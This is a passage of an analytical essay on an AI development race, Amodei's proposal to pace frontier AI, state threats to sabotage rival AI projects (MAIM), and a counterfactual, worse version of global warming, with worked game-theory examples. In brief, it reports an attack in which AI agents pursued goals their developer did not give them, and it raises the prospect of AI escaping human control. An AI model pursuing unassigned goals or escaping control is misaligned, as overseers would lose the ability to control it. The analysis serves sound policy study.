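In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons, the Hugging Face attack and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. The essay links its central phrase to an employees' letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees can put pressure on a company that depends on a few skilled people, and Amodei says other companies become much more interested in a safety practice once recruits cite it as their reason for choosing Anthropic.

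Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing did not mean halting training.

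Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. At a staff meeting, he had already raised the idea of pausing voluntarily alongside rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". He added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would prevent some misuse but would not stop a developer from using its newest model internally to build the next one. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan in his reply.

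President Trump refused. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In the model's terms, Trump was claiming that enmity is high, because a country that comes second would lose everything that matters. The article also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

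### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November Amodei announced further steps. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others would follow. Smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the delay.

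Unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's six-week delay did not follow a safety incident, according to Amodei, so it is better evidence that a developer will slow down before something goes wrong. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay could use up almost half of it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It had presumably trained them well before it knew of Anthropic's delay, so the releases do not show how it would respond to a rival's restraint.

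Critics doubted that the delay was much of a sacrifice. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's documents are the only source for the original and new dates. In its October share prospectus, the company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. It released new models on 9 November and went public ten days later. Tech Trenches still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

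In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day wait Amodei proposes is far too short. He assumes that AI, once it can improve itself, might need six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, so waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days. He wants developers to stop altogether, and compares Amodei's proposal to slowing a car slightly in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

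Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are very large, and that it can be built safely. He instead asks Congress for a law covering risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement and the general pace of progress. The law would require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, several times as long as Anthropic's own wait. This gap fits the race model well, because a developer that waited three months alone could lose its place, but would lose much less ground if all its competitors had to wait too.

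OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. It wants limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human ability, and it wants developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each new capability threshold. The company says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A developer in an assurance game would describe its problem this way, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to do so.

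A clearer sign of a developer's preferences is whether it would accept a rule that others could check and enforce. Amodei has asked for such a rule, although Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* objects that testing requirements would suit rich companies and hurt developers of open-source models. Webtekno notes that OpenAI's proposal has no enforcement mechanism. OpenAI does plan to publish its progress in "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist admits that the figure is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify it. In the race model, publishing such figures without an agreement could make matters worse by showing everyone how close their rivals are.

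A rival has less reason to trust a promise to slow down if it cannot confirm that the promise is being kept. Evaluators inside the companies might solve part of this problem. But according to the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they have not yet received the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

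### Is a catastrophe likely enough to matter?

The race model starts from the assumption that a careless developer may cause a disaster, so it cannot be used to show that AI is dangerous. If that assumption is wrong, competition brings useful products sooner and slowing down does harm. Amodei himself mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

The incidents of 2026 do little to settle the matter. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. World GDP is above 100 trillion dollars a year, which puts Bostrom's economic threshold for civilisational devastation upwards of 500 trillion, about a thousand times the damage if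 it reached 500 billion.

Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing as AI becomes more powerful, and a system that escaped human control might do far more than bring down the internet. This is a forecast, however. The attack shows that agents can pursue goals their developer didn't give them, which is one requirement for a much larger disaster, but it doesn't show how likely such a disaster is.

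Developers who believe the risk is tiny may be the most willing to race. A persuasive argument that AI is safe would therefore make an agreement seem less necessary, even if the argument were wrong.

### Developers would suffer too

A company has a strong reason to be careful, because causing a worldwide catastrophe would probably destroy the company and kill its staff.

The race model already includes this loss, since a disaster is worth 0 to the team that causes it. A team's enmity depends on how bad losing the race would be for it compared with a disaster. A chief executive who expected to die in a catastrophe but to live comfortably after a rival's success would have low enmity. When two teams know nothing about their capabilities and µ is 1, the risk disappears if enmity is 0.5 or less. The objection is therefore a good argument against using an enmity of 1 for companies that merely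 want a larger market share.

It is weaker when leaders think defeat would be nearly as bad as death, as some governments might. It also doesn't apply to smaller disasters, which a developer could survive. In the examples with more information, an enmity of 0.5 can still leave a large risk when a rival is close behind.

### Talking a race into existence

Enmity depends partly on what leaders believe about losing, and what others say can change those beliefs. If one government announces that the winner will take everything, its rival has more reason to fear coming second. In the two-team example without information, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk of disaster from 0 to 50 per cent, even with the same technology.

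A developer that joins the race can also draw others into it. thezvi argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads others to pursue it too. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company sets an example of responsible conduct and its competitors copy it. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The strategy reduces total risk only if the benefit of spreading better practices outweighs the harm of losing time, and nobody has measured either effect.

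OpenAI's leaders now reject the idea of a single winner and say they want an industry "in which many companies can succeed", as quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. If developers believed that many companies could succeed, falling behind would matter less to them and they would have less reason to cut back on safety. But such statements alone will not convince them if investors keep rewarding whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes an outright race among the companies for market share and investors' money, and argues that they should not be allowed to police themselves.

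### Companies or states

Bostrom defines a Type-2a vulnerability in terms of "powerful actors", but in his paper's conclusion he writes of "a few powerful state actors". With nuclear weapons, the powerful actors are states. With AI, they include both the companies that train the models and decide when to launch them, and the governments that decide what those companies may do.

The American companies in the race all answer to one government, so they are not in the semi-anarchic condition that Bostrom describes. Congress could impose the same waiting period on all of them and fine those that ignored it. Amodei notes that some agreements between companies face legal difficulties and would need government support, so the government can also hinder cooperation. If the American companies keep racing, it will be because of a political decision not to stop them.

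No such authority stands above the United States and China. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day waiting period delayed the next model by the full 90 days, two of them would use up a six-month lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because other research could continue during the wait. But a president who thinks coming second would be a disaster has a reason to refuse even a modest delay, and refusing also keeps the domestic race going.

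Companies and states are therefore both powerful actors in this case, but the rivalry between states is harder to end and may be more dangerous. EA Forum's *ai race* warns that a race between national governments, rather than private firms, could increase global instability and make a war between great powers more likely. Unlike a company, a government that falls behind has armed forces and spies, and could threaten to sabotage the leader's project.

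## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A state that is losing an AI race might attack the leader's project before it succeeds. If success would give the leader lasting dominance, the losing state may never again be as strong relative to its rival, so striking early can seem better than waiting. Some strategists hope to use this danger to create stability by having each side threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to giving the other dominance.

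### Preventive attack and promises that cannot bind

A pre-emptive attack is meant to hit an enemy who seems about to strike. Fear of such a strike was behind the first-strike threshold in the Cold War. A preventive attack responds to a slower danger, a future shift in power. Karl Mueller of RAND writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that pre-emptive war may be lawful, but preventive war usually is not. Sabotaging a rival's AI project would normally be preventive, because the rival is not about to attack anyone, though writers on AI often call it pre-emptive.

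War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually a peaceful settlement that both would prefer. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why rational states sometimes fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. They may also face a commitment problem, where nothing forces either side to keep a promise later. Fearon attributes preventive war to the commitment problem rather than to the growth of a rival's power in itself.

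Suppose states A and B dispute a resource that will yield 20 this year and 100 over all later years. If they go to war now, A has a 70 per cent chance of winning everything, and each side loses 10 by fighting. War is then worth 74 to A and 26 to B, so both would do better with a peaceful split of 80 and 40.

But next year B's new AI will cut A's chance of winning to 20 per cent. B could then expect 70 from a war over the remaining 100, so it would concede at most 30. Even if A took all 20 available this year, it would end up with 50, less than the 74 it can expect from fighting now. B would promise A a larger share, but A has no reason to believe that B will keep the promise once B is stronger.

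If the AI cut A's chance of winning only to 60 per cent, B would later concede up to 70. A could then get as much as 90 without fighting and would have no reason to attack. The danger therefore comes from shifts in power that are large compared with the cost of war.

### Waiting or striking, year by year

A rival may never achieve a breakthrough in AI, so a state that fears one has to decide each year whether to sabotage the rival's project or wait. Suppose the rival's annual chance of a breakthrough rises for five years, after which the state expects to have adequate defences. A breakthrough would cause the state a loss of 100. Sabotage would prevent a breakthrough for that year only and would cause a loss of 15, mostly through retaliation and the risk of war. The table shows the expected loss from each year onwards, assuming that the state makes the better choice in every later year.

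| Year | Chance of a breakthrough that year | Expected loss if it waits | Expected loss if it sabotages | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 41 | 55 | Wait |
| 2 | 5% | 40 | 52 | Wait |
| 3 | 10% | 37 | 45 | Wait |
| 4 | 20% | 32 | 30 | Sabotage |
| 5 | 40% | 40 | 15 | Sabotage |

In year 4, sabotage is only slightly better than waiting. Waiting brings a 20 per cent chance of losing 100 and an 80 per cent chance of reaching year 5 and carrying out sabotage then, at a loss of 15. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 32, compared with 30 for sabotage in both years.

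The state would act much sooner if a single attack could end the project for good. It would lose 15 by striking in year 1 and an expected 16.7 by waiting a year and then striking, so it would strike at once, even though the chance of a breakthrough that year is only 2 per cent. It has a reason to wait only if the danger might pass without an attack. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that the project fails or the two states reach an agreement, waiting until year 2 lowers the expected loss to 13.7.

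Doubt about what a breakthrough would bring has the opposite effect. Suppose the state sees only a 50 per cent chance that a breakthrough would give the rival lasting dominance, and expects to lose 10 otherwise. Its expected loss from a breakthrough is then 55 instead of 100, and in the original example it waits until year 5 to attack. If it puts the chance of dominance at 25 per cent, it never attacks.

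*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that RAND ran on how the US government should respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

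False alarms complicate the choice further. Suppose the state's spies and satellites raise an alarm 80 per cent of the time when a breakthrough is coming and 20 per cent of the time when one is not. In year 3, an alarm raises the chance of a breakthrough from 10 to 31 per cent, which is high enough to make sabotage the better choice. But 69 per cent of the attacks after such alarms would hit a project that was not about to succeed.

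The same intelligence can also prevent an attack. If year 5 passes without an alarm, the chance falls from 40 to 14 per cent, just below the 15 per cent at which sabotage becomes worthwhile. With a false alarm rate of 60 per cent, an alarm in year 3 would raise the chance only to 13 per cent, so a government would attack only if it overestimated how reliable its intelligence was.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

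In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage to stop anyone from bidding for dominance. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. They argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because disabling a threatening project is relatively easy.

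A state could respond to a rival's AI project with espionage, then escalate to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. A state that can use the milder measures does not have to choose between war and surrender, and a rival that knows this may stop before the conflict escalates further.

The earlier example shows how the threat could work. If nobody interferes, the rival has about a 60 per cent chance of a breakthrough over the five years. If it expects sabotage in years 4 and 5, it has only the first three years to succeed, and its chance falls to 16 per cent. Suppose the project costs the rival 20 and success is worth 100. It can expect to gain 40 without sabotage but to lose 4 with it, so the threat is enough to stop it from starting, and no sabotage is needed.

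The threat does not deter a rival if the sabotage would come too late. A rival that expects sabotage only in year 5 has a 33 per cent chance of success by then. Its expected gain is 13, so it has a reason to go ahead.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM is not a strategy for winning the race, because mutual deterrence would slow both sides down. According to *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the regime would also limit a country's own AI development. Threatening China while letting American companies build superintelligence would be a different policy.

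### How it compares with nuclear deterrence

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works only if rivals can see each other's progress, disable each other's projects, tell which acts would provoke sabotage, and keep any conflict from escalating. Nuclear deterrence meets some of these conditions more easily.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | A large nuclear attack is obvious | Dangerous research may look like ordinary commercial work |
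| Vulnerability | Cities must be exposed and retaliatory forces safe | AI projects must be exposed |
| Red line | Use of a nuclear weapon | No obvious level of AI capability |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the breakthrough |
| Control of escalation | Very difficult once nuclear war begins | Easier on the low rungs, but states have little experience with them |

The most important difference between sabotage and nuclear retaliation is timing. Nuclear retaliation responds to something that has already happened, while sabotage depends on a forecast of what a rival's project will achieve. If the forecast is wrong, a government can start a conflict to prevent a breakthrough that would not have happened anyway.

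A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is in one respect more believable than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage done in time still protects the country that carries it out. A country that has already lost its cities gains little by destroying someone else's. Mueller observes that carrying out a threat is sometimes simply in the interest of whoever made it. But nuclear weapons are so destructive that even a small chance of their use deters, and a rival may be more willing to risk sabotage.

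The country that was ahead would also have more to fear, because it would lose more if each side destroyed the other's AI project. Mueller compares a state that is behind to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. To deter its rival, the leader would then need to threaten something worse than sabotage in return, which brings it closer to war.

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that it is weakened when AI projects are well protected, whereas hidden submarines strengthened nuclear deterrence because they were hard to attack. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Yet governments have other good reasons to protect their data centres, such as keeping out terrorists and thieves. Mueller says a state cannot fully protect its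 projects to discourage attack while also leaving them as exposed as possible to reassure its rivals.

Hendrycks and colleagues favour building data centres at remote sites, where an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to a wider war. But remote sites would also be more tempting to attack. Mueller mentions the opposite measure, placing likely targets near civilians so that an attacker has more reason to fear escalation.

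### Can rivals see enough in time?

Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. Satellites can find large buildings and power lines, but they cannot show what researchers have discovered. If better software quadruples what each chip can do, 100,000 chips can do work that once needed 400,000. A red line based on the number of chips would then permit a much more capable AI than intended.

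Inspectors would face a related problem. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are closely integrated and often do the same things. Inspecting either would therefore mean looking into another country's military and economic secrets. This would matter less if a superintelligence project were large and separate from everyday AI services, but a company could use the same data centres for both.

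*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, is more confident about espionage, because China has strong reasons to follow American AI closely and American projects probably lack the security to stop its spying. But IAPS says influential people in China, many of whom doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, might see the evidence and still not believe it. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could also surprise even a well-informed government.

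Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertain period before AGI arrives is more dangerous than AGI itself, because states may misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster, more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage sees speed as the danger, because fierce competition makes companies and countries neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but states that fear sabotage have a strong reason to hide their work.

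### Can sabotage stop the project?

MIRI identifies a further assumption, that stopping an AI project at some detectable stage would prevent the development of smarter-than-human systems. If a project depends on one site, a single successful attack may stop it. If it can continue at any one of ten sites, and an attack has an independent 80 per cent chance of disabling each, the chance of disabling all ten is about 11 per cent. An attack on several sites could still cause a long delay, but it would leave the researchers and their knowledge in place, and the victim would probably protect the rest of its project better.

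Dispersing the work also has a drawback, because training one large model across distant sites requires moving a lot of data between them. A very large project may therefore remain easier to disrupt than a small one. Better software would make dispersal easier by reducing the number of chips the project needed.

A covert attack can fail as a threat because the target may not know what caused the damage. The project's owner may blame a software fault and start again, or blame the wrong country and retaliate against it. Mueller notes that subtle attacks are easier to deny but may also achieve less.

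### Where to draw the line

AI capabilities tend to grow in steps, and each step may look harmless compared with the last. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that MAIM has no obvious threshold, relies on intelligence that may be wrong, and makes a threat that rivals may not believe. Setting the threshold too low would risk war over a useful medical or commercial system, but if it is too high, a rival may make the breakthrough before the government acts.

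Mueller grants that announcing a precise line can make a threat more credible, but a rival can then safely go right up to the line, when a vague warning might have kept it further away. American and Russian leaders have also repeatedly failed to carry out such threats in recent years, which gives rivals a reason to test the next one.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is also sceptical of the nuclear analogy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to such critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that capable states would threaten sabotage anyway, so the choice is between a disorderly version of MAIM and one with agreed measures to make it more stable.

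This is a good reply to people who would prefer a world without such threats. It works less well against Arnold and MIRI, because a state can have a strong incentive to stop a breakthrough and still fail to anticipate it. The reply also assumes that leaders expect the advantage to be insurmountable. In the earlier example, a state that thought dominance unlikely never attacked.

### Would the winner really dominate?

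In his chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon doubts that AGI could overturn nuclear deterrence. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AGI made a country's economy much larger, that country still could not safely conquer a nuclear power.

Fearon argues that the winner would need either a reliable disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence to escape this limit. He doubts that AGI would remove the usual obstacles to a first strike, such as decoys and the lack of any realistic test. The victim could also choose its moves at random, and no computer can predict a coin toss without the necessary information. Better missile defence would encourage states to deliver bombs by other means.

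Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A country with weaker conventional forces can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. This limits what the winner of an AI race could demand, at least from another nuclear power.

Fearon's argument is weaker for small nuclear forces such as North Korea's, which are the most vulnerable to better sensors and more accurate missiles. He also concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate a country's leaders or commanders, although he considers such power fanciful. A rival might also fear that its competitor would lose control of a superintelligence, which would be dangerous even if no one gained dominance.

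Leaders could also attack because they believe in an advantage that does not exist. Mueller thinks their expectations of AI matter more for deterrence than what AI can actually do. He cites Japan, whose leaders went to war in desperation in 1941 because peace on the available terms seemed worse. A convincing case that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI might therefore reduce the risk of sabotage even before anyone builds it.

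### RAND's alternatives

Mueller sorts the ways of discouraging an attack into protection, threats of retaliation, and reassurance. Protection has to cover many possible targets, because an attacker can choose the weakest one. Reassurance would make the status quo more attractive, for example by sharing some technology or being open about research. China may not need much discouragement, since it could prefer to let American companies lead and then copy what works, and sabotaging them would defeat that plan.

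Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI. It would strengthen its AI industry against disruption and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. In the worked example, such preparations would reduce the state's loss from a rival's breakthrough. If that loss fell from 100 to 35, the state would not sabotage the rival's project in year 4 or earlier. It would be close to indifferent in year 5, when waiting would mean a loss of 14 and sabotage a loss of 15. These preparations require no agreement with the rival, but the rival might mistake new defences for preparations to attack.

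*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model AI competition between the United States and China. The two countries would achieve the highest economic growth by cooperating, but in the basic version of the model, a prisoner's dilemma, both choose sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Repeated play often helps players cooperate, so this result depends heavily on the assumed payoffs. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intend.

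Estimates of the risk of war differ. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios and judge war unlikely in absolute terms. Both conclusions rest on judgement, because no country has yet been in this position. A later version of Burdette and Demelash's study, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds that an attack is most likely when leaders expect whoever develops advanced AI first to gain a decisive and lasting advantage.

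Burdette and Demelash also think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A state that has just built AGI may be at its strongest relative to its rivals, and its advantage will soon shrink if they are only months behind. The rivals could promise not to use their own AGI against it, but it would have no more reason to trust them than they had to trust it during the race.

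## Global warming and a worse version of it

Global warming comes from billions of people who drive, heat their homes, eat meat and buy factory goods, none of whom could cause devastation alone. A nuclear standoff or an AI race, by contrast, involves a handful of governments and companies. Bostrom uses an imaginary, much more severe version of global warming as his main example of a Type-2b vulnerability, in which many small harms add up to devastation.

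### The arithmetic of many small harms

Suppose 4 billion of the world's 8 billion people each gain $100 from some act, and together these acts cost every person on Earth $50,000.

| | One person's act | All 4 billion acts |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to those who act | $100 | $400 billion |
| Harm to the whole world | $100,000 | $400 trillion |
| Harm to each person on Earth | 0.00125 cents | $50,000 |

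Each contributor causes 100,000 dollars of harm but bears only about a thousandth of a cent of it. Stopping would cost a contributor 100 dollars and save them almost nothing, so a selfish one carries on. Each contributor is 49,900 dollars worse off overall, and everyone else loses the full 50,000. The total harm is a little below Bostrom's economic threshold for devastation, which would be more than 500 trillion dollars, or about 62,500 dollars per person.

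Someone who cared about a stranger's dollar even a five-hundredth as much as their own would stop, because they would count the harm as $200 and the gain as $100. But nobody notices losing a thousandth of a cent, so people can easily conclude that one more act does no harm.

That conclusion can be wrong even if the harm happens all at once. Suppose the whole 400 trillion dollars is lost when the number of contributors passes some limit, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 4,000,000,000. Each contributor then has a 1 in 4 billion chance of pushing the number past the limit, so the expected harm from each is again 100,000 dollars.

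A government, unlike an individual, counts the harm to all its citizens. In a country of 8 million people, half of whom contribute, the contributors gain 400 million dollars. They cause 400 billion dollars of harm worldwide, and the country bears a thousandth of it, which is also 400 million dollars. Any larger country would therefore benefit from banning the act, whatever other countries did.

Global warming is harder to solve because cutting emissions costs far more relative to the harm it prevents. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does 200 dollars of damage worldwide and costs 50 dollars to avoid. The world would gain 150 dollars by avoiding it, but a country that bears 10 per cent of the damage would spend 50 dollars to save itself 20. Only a country that bore more than a quarter of the world's damage would have a selfish reason to act alone.

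### Would less than 1 per cent of income be enough?

Bostrom guesses that a reward of about 100 dollars, less than 1 per cent of world GDP per person, would tempt half of humanity into an act that destroys civilisation if that many people do it.

His only evidence is how little most people give to global charity. He cites no data on giving, and no survey or experiment. Charity is also an imperfect comparison, since many people give little because they doubt their money will do any good.

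Survey answers suggest the opposite. *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (Andre et al., 2024) reports on interviews with about 130,000 people in 125 countries, in which some 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. If they all meant it, fewer than a third of people would give in to a temptation of that size, and Bostrom's imaginary civilisation would survive.

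Respondents could say yes without having to pay, so the true figure is probably lower. But they guessed that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would pay. Some people may therefore decline to pay because they expect others to decline, rather than because they value the money so highly. Half of humanity might then take the 1 per cent, as Bostrom suspects, even though most of them would have refused it if they had trusted everyone else to refuse.

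### Bostrom's "worse global warming"

When Bostrom wrote his paper, typical forecasts for a world that took no significant action were 3 to 4.5°C of warming between 2000 and 2100. His counterfactual makes the problem worse in several ways. The table compares these changes with current knowledge, largely from the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science.

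| Bostrom's change | The actual world |
|---|---|
| The climate is several times more sensitive, giving 15 or 20°C of warming instead of 3°C | Doubling carbon dioxide eventually brings about 3°C, and very likely between 2 and 5°C |
| Fossil fuels are more abundant and cheaper to extract | Existing and planned power plants, factories and other equipment would already emit too much for a 1.5°C limit |
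| Clean energy is dearer and technically harder | Solar power and batteries have become far cheaper |
| Gases build up with little visible effect, then temperatures shoot up | Warming rises roughly in step with total emissions, though some effects lag by centuries |
| Geoengineering is impossible | Reflecting sunlight looks feasible and cheap, but carries its own dangers |

The first change contributes most to the scenario, but Bostrom concedes a problem with it. In the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, the air held around 4,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly ten times as much as when he was writing. That is a little over three doublings. Ignoring the slightly dimmer sun of the time, they would cause about 10°C of warming at 3°C per doubling, but about 50°C at 15°C per doubling, and complex life could hardly have developed in such heat.

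He therefore suggests a less far-fetched version involving chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial gases that governments phased out under the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. CFCs are also very potent greenhouse gases. Industry might have found uses for them on a far larger scale, and the effects on the climate would have been delayed but dramatic. This version is more convincing because CFCs hardly occur in nature, so we can't look to the Earth's history for reassurance about their effects.

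Bostrom's delayed, abrupt warming would be particularly hard to prevent, since people would have little reason to act until it was too late. Actual warming is easier to see coming. In *Climate Change 2021*, the IPCC estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) gives a similar figure in its *Emissions Gap Report 2026*. Five more years of emissions at the current rate, or about 200 billion tonnes, would raise peak warming by around 0.1°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). But ice sheets respond over centuries, and the IPCC cannot rule out abrupt changes in some parts of the climate system.

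### Where present policies lead

The world has warmed by about 1.4°C since pre-industrial times, according to The Straits Times' *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action, UN chief warns*.

| Assumption | Warming above pre-industrial levels |
|---|---|
| Current policies continue | Up to 2.8°C by 2100, and rising |
| Countries carry out their pledges and then make similar efforts | 2.6°C |
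| They also meet their extra net-zero targets | 2.1°C |
| Emissions fall along the most ambitious path UNEP assessed | A peak of 1.7 to 1.8°C, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100 |

Bostrom's range of 3 to 4.5°C measures warming from 2000, when the world had already warmed by a little under 1°C, so it would be roughly 4 to 5.5°C on UNEP's scale. Projected warming under current policies is therefore more than a degree lower than he described, although his range assumed no significant effort to cut emissions.

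Most of that improvement is not recent. The 2025 edition of the report also projected up to 2.8°C under current policies, down from 3.1°C the year before, and PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) notes that 0.1°C of that drop came from changes in method. The projection based on countries' pledges has since risen from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C. Hindustan Times' *If current policies continue, warming could reach 2.8°C within this century* (2026) explains that UNEP attributes this rise to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and to revised estimates of past emissions.

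To follow UNEP's most ambitious path, the world would have to cut its emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. The pledges amount to 11 to 15 per cent. Global emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 0.1 billion less than in 2024. That difference is too small to show whether emissions have peaked.

The same path requires countries to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century. At 100 dollars a tonne, that would cost 32 trillion dollars. Removal has the same incentive problem as cutting emissions, because whoever pays gets only a small share of the benefit.

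### Whether actual warming would devastate civilisation

The usual estimates of the harm from global warming under present policies are far below both of Bostrom's thresholds, which are 1.2 billion deaths and the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade.

Bressler (2021), in *The Mortality Cost of Carbon*, projected 83 million additional deaths by 2100 if the world warmed by 4.1°C. That toll is about 7 per cent of Bostrom's threshold, and the projection assumes much more warming than UNEP now expects. It counts deaths from changes in temperature but not from wars or famines.

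Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimate that each degree of warming reduces world GDP by about 12 per cent, much more than most earlier studies found. If that held for the additional 1.4°C expected under current policies, the loss would be about 17 per cent. Twice that loss would still be less than half of world GDP.

The 17 per cent loss is also measured against the economy as it would be without warming. An economy growing at 2 per cent a year would be more than four times its present size in 2100, and after losing 17 per cent it would still be about three and a half times as large as today. Bostrom's comparison with the Great Depression suggests he meant a fall in output from the level people were used to.

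These averages are a poor guide to the worst cases. The IPCC also estimates that rising carbon dioxide warms the world by 1.8°C by the time its concentration has doubled, with a very likely upper limit of 2.4°C. If the upper limit were correct, current policies might lead to roughly 3.7°C of warming. Nobody knows how likely it is that crop failures or mass migration at that temperature would cause a large war. Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argue that researchers have badly neglected such outcomes. Actual warming has the incentives of a Type-2b vulnerability, but the evidence does not show that it would make devastation "extremely likely", as the definition requires.

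### Groups that have to reach a target

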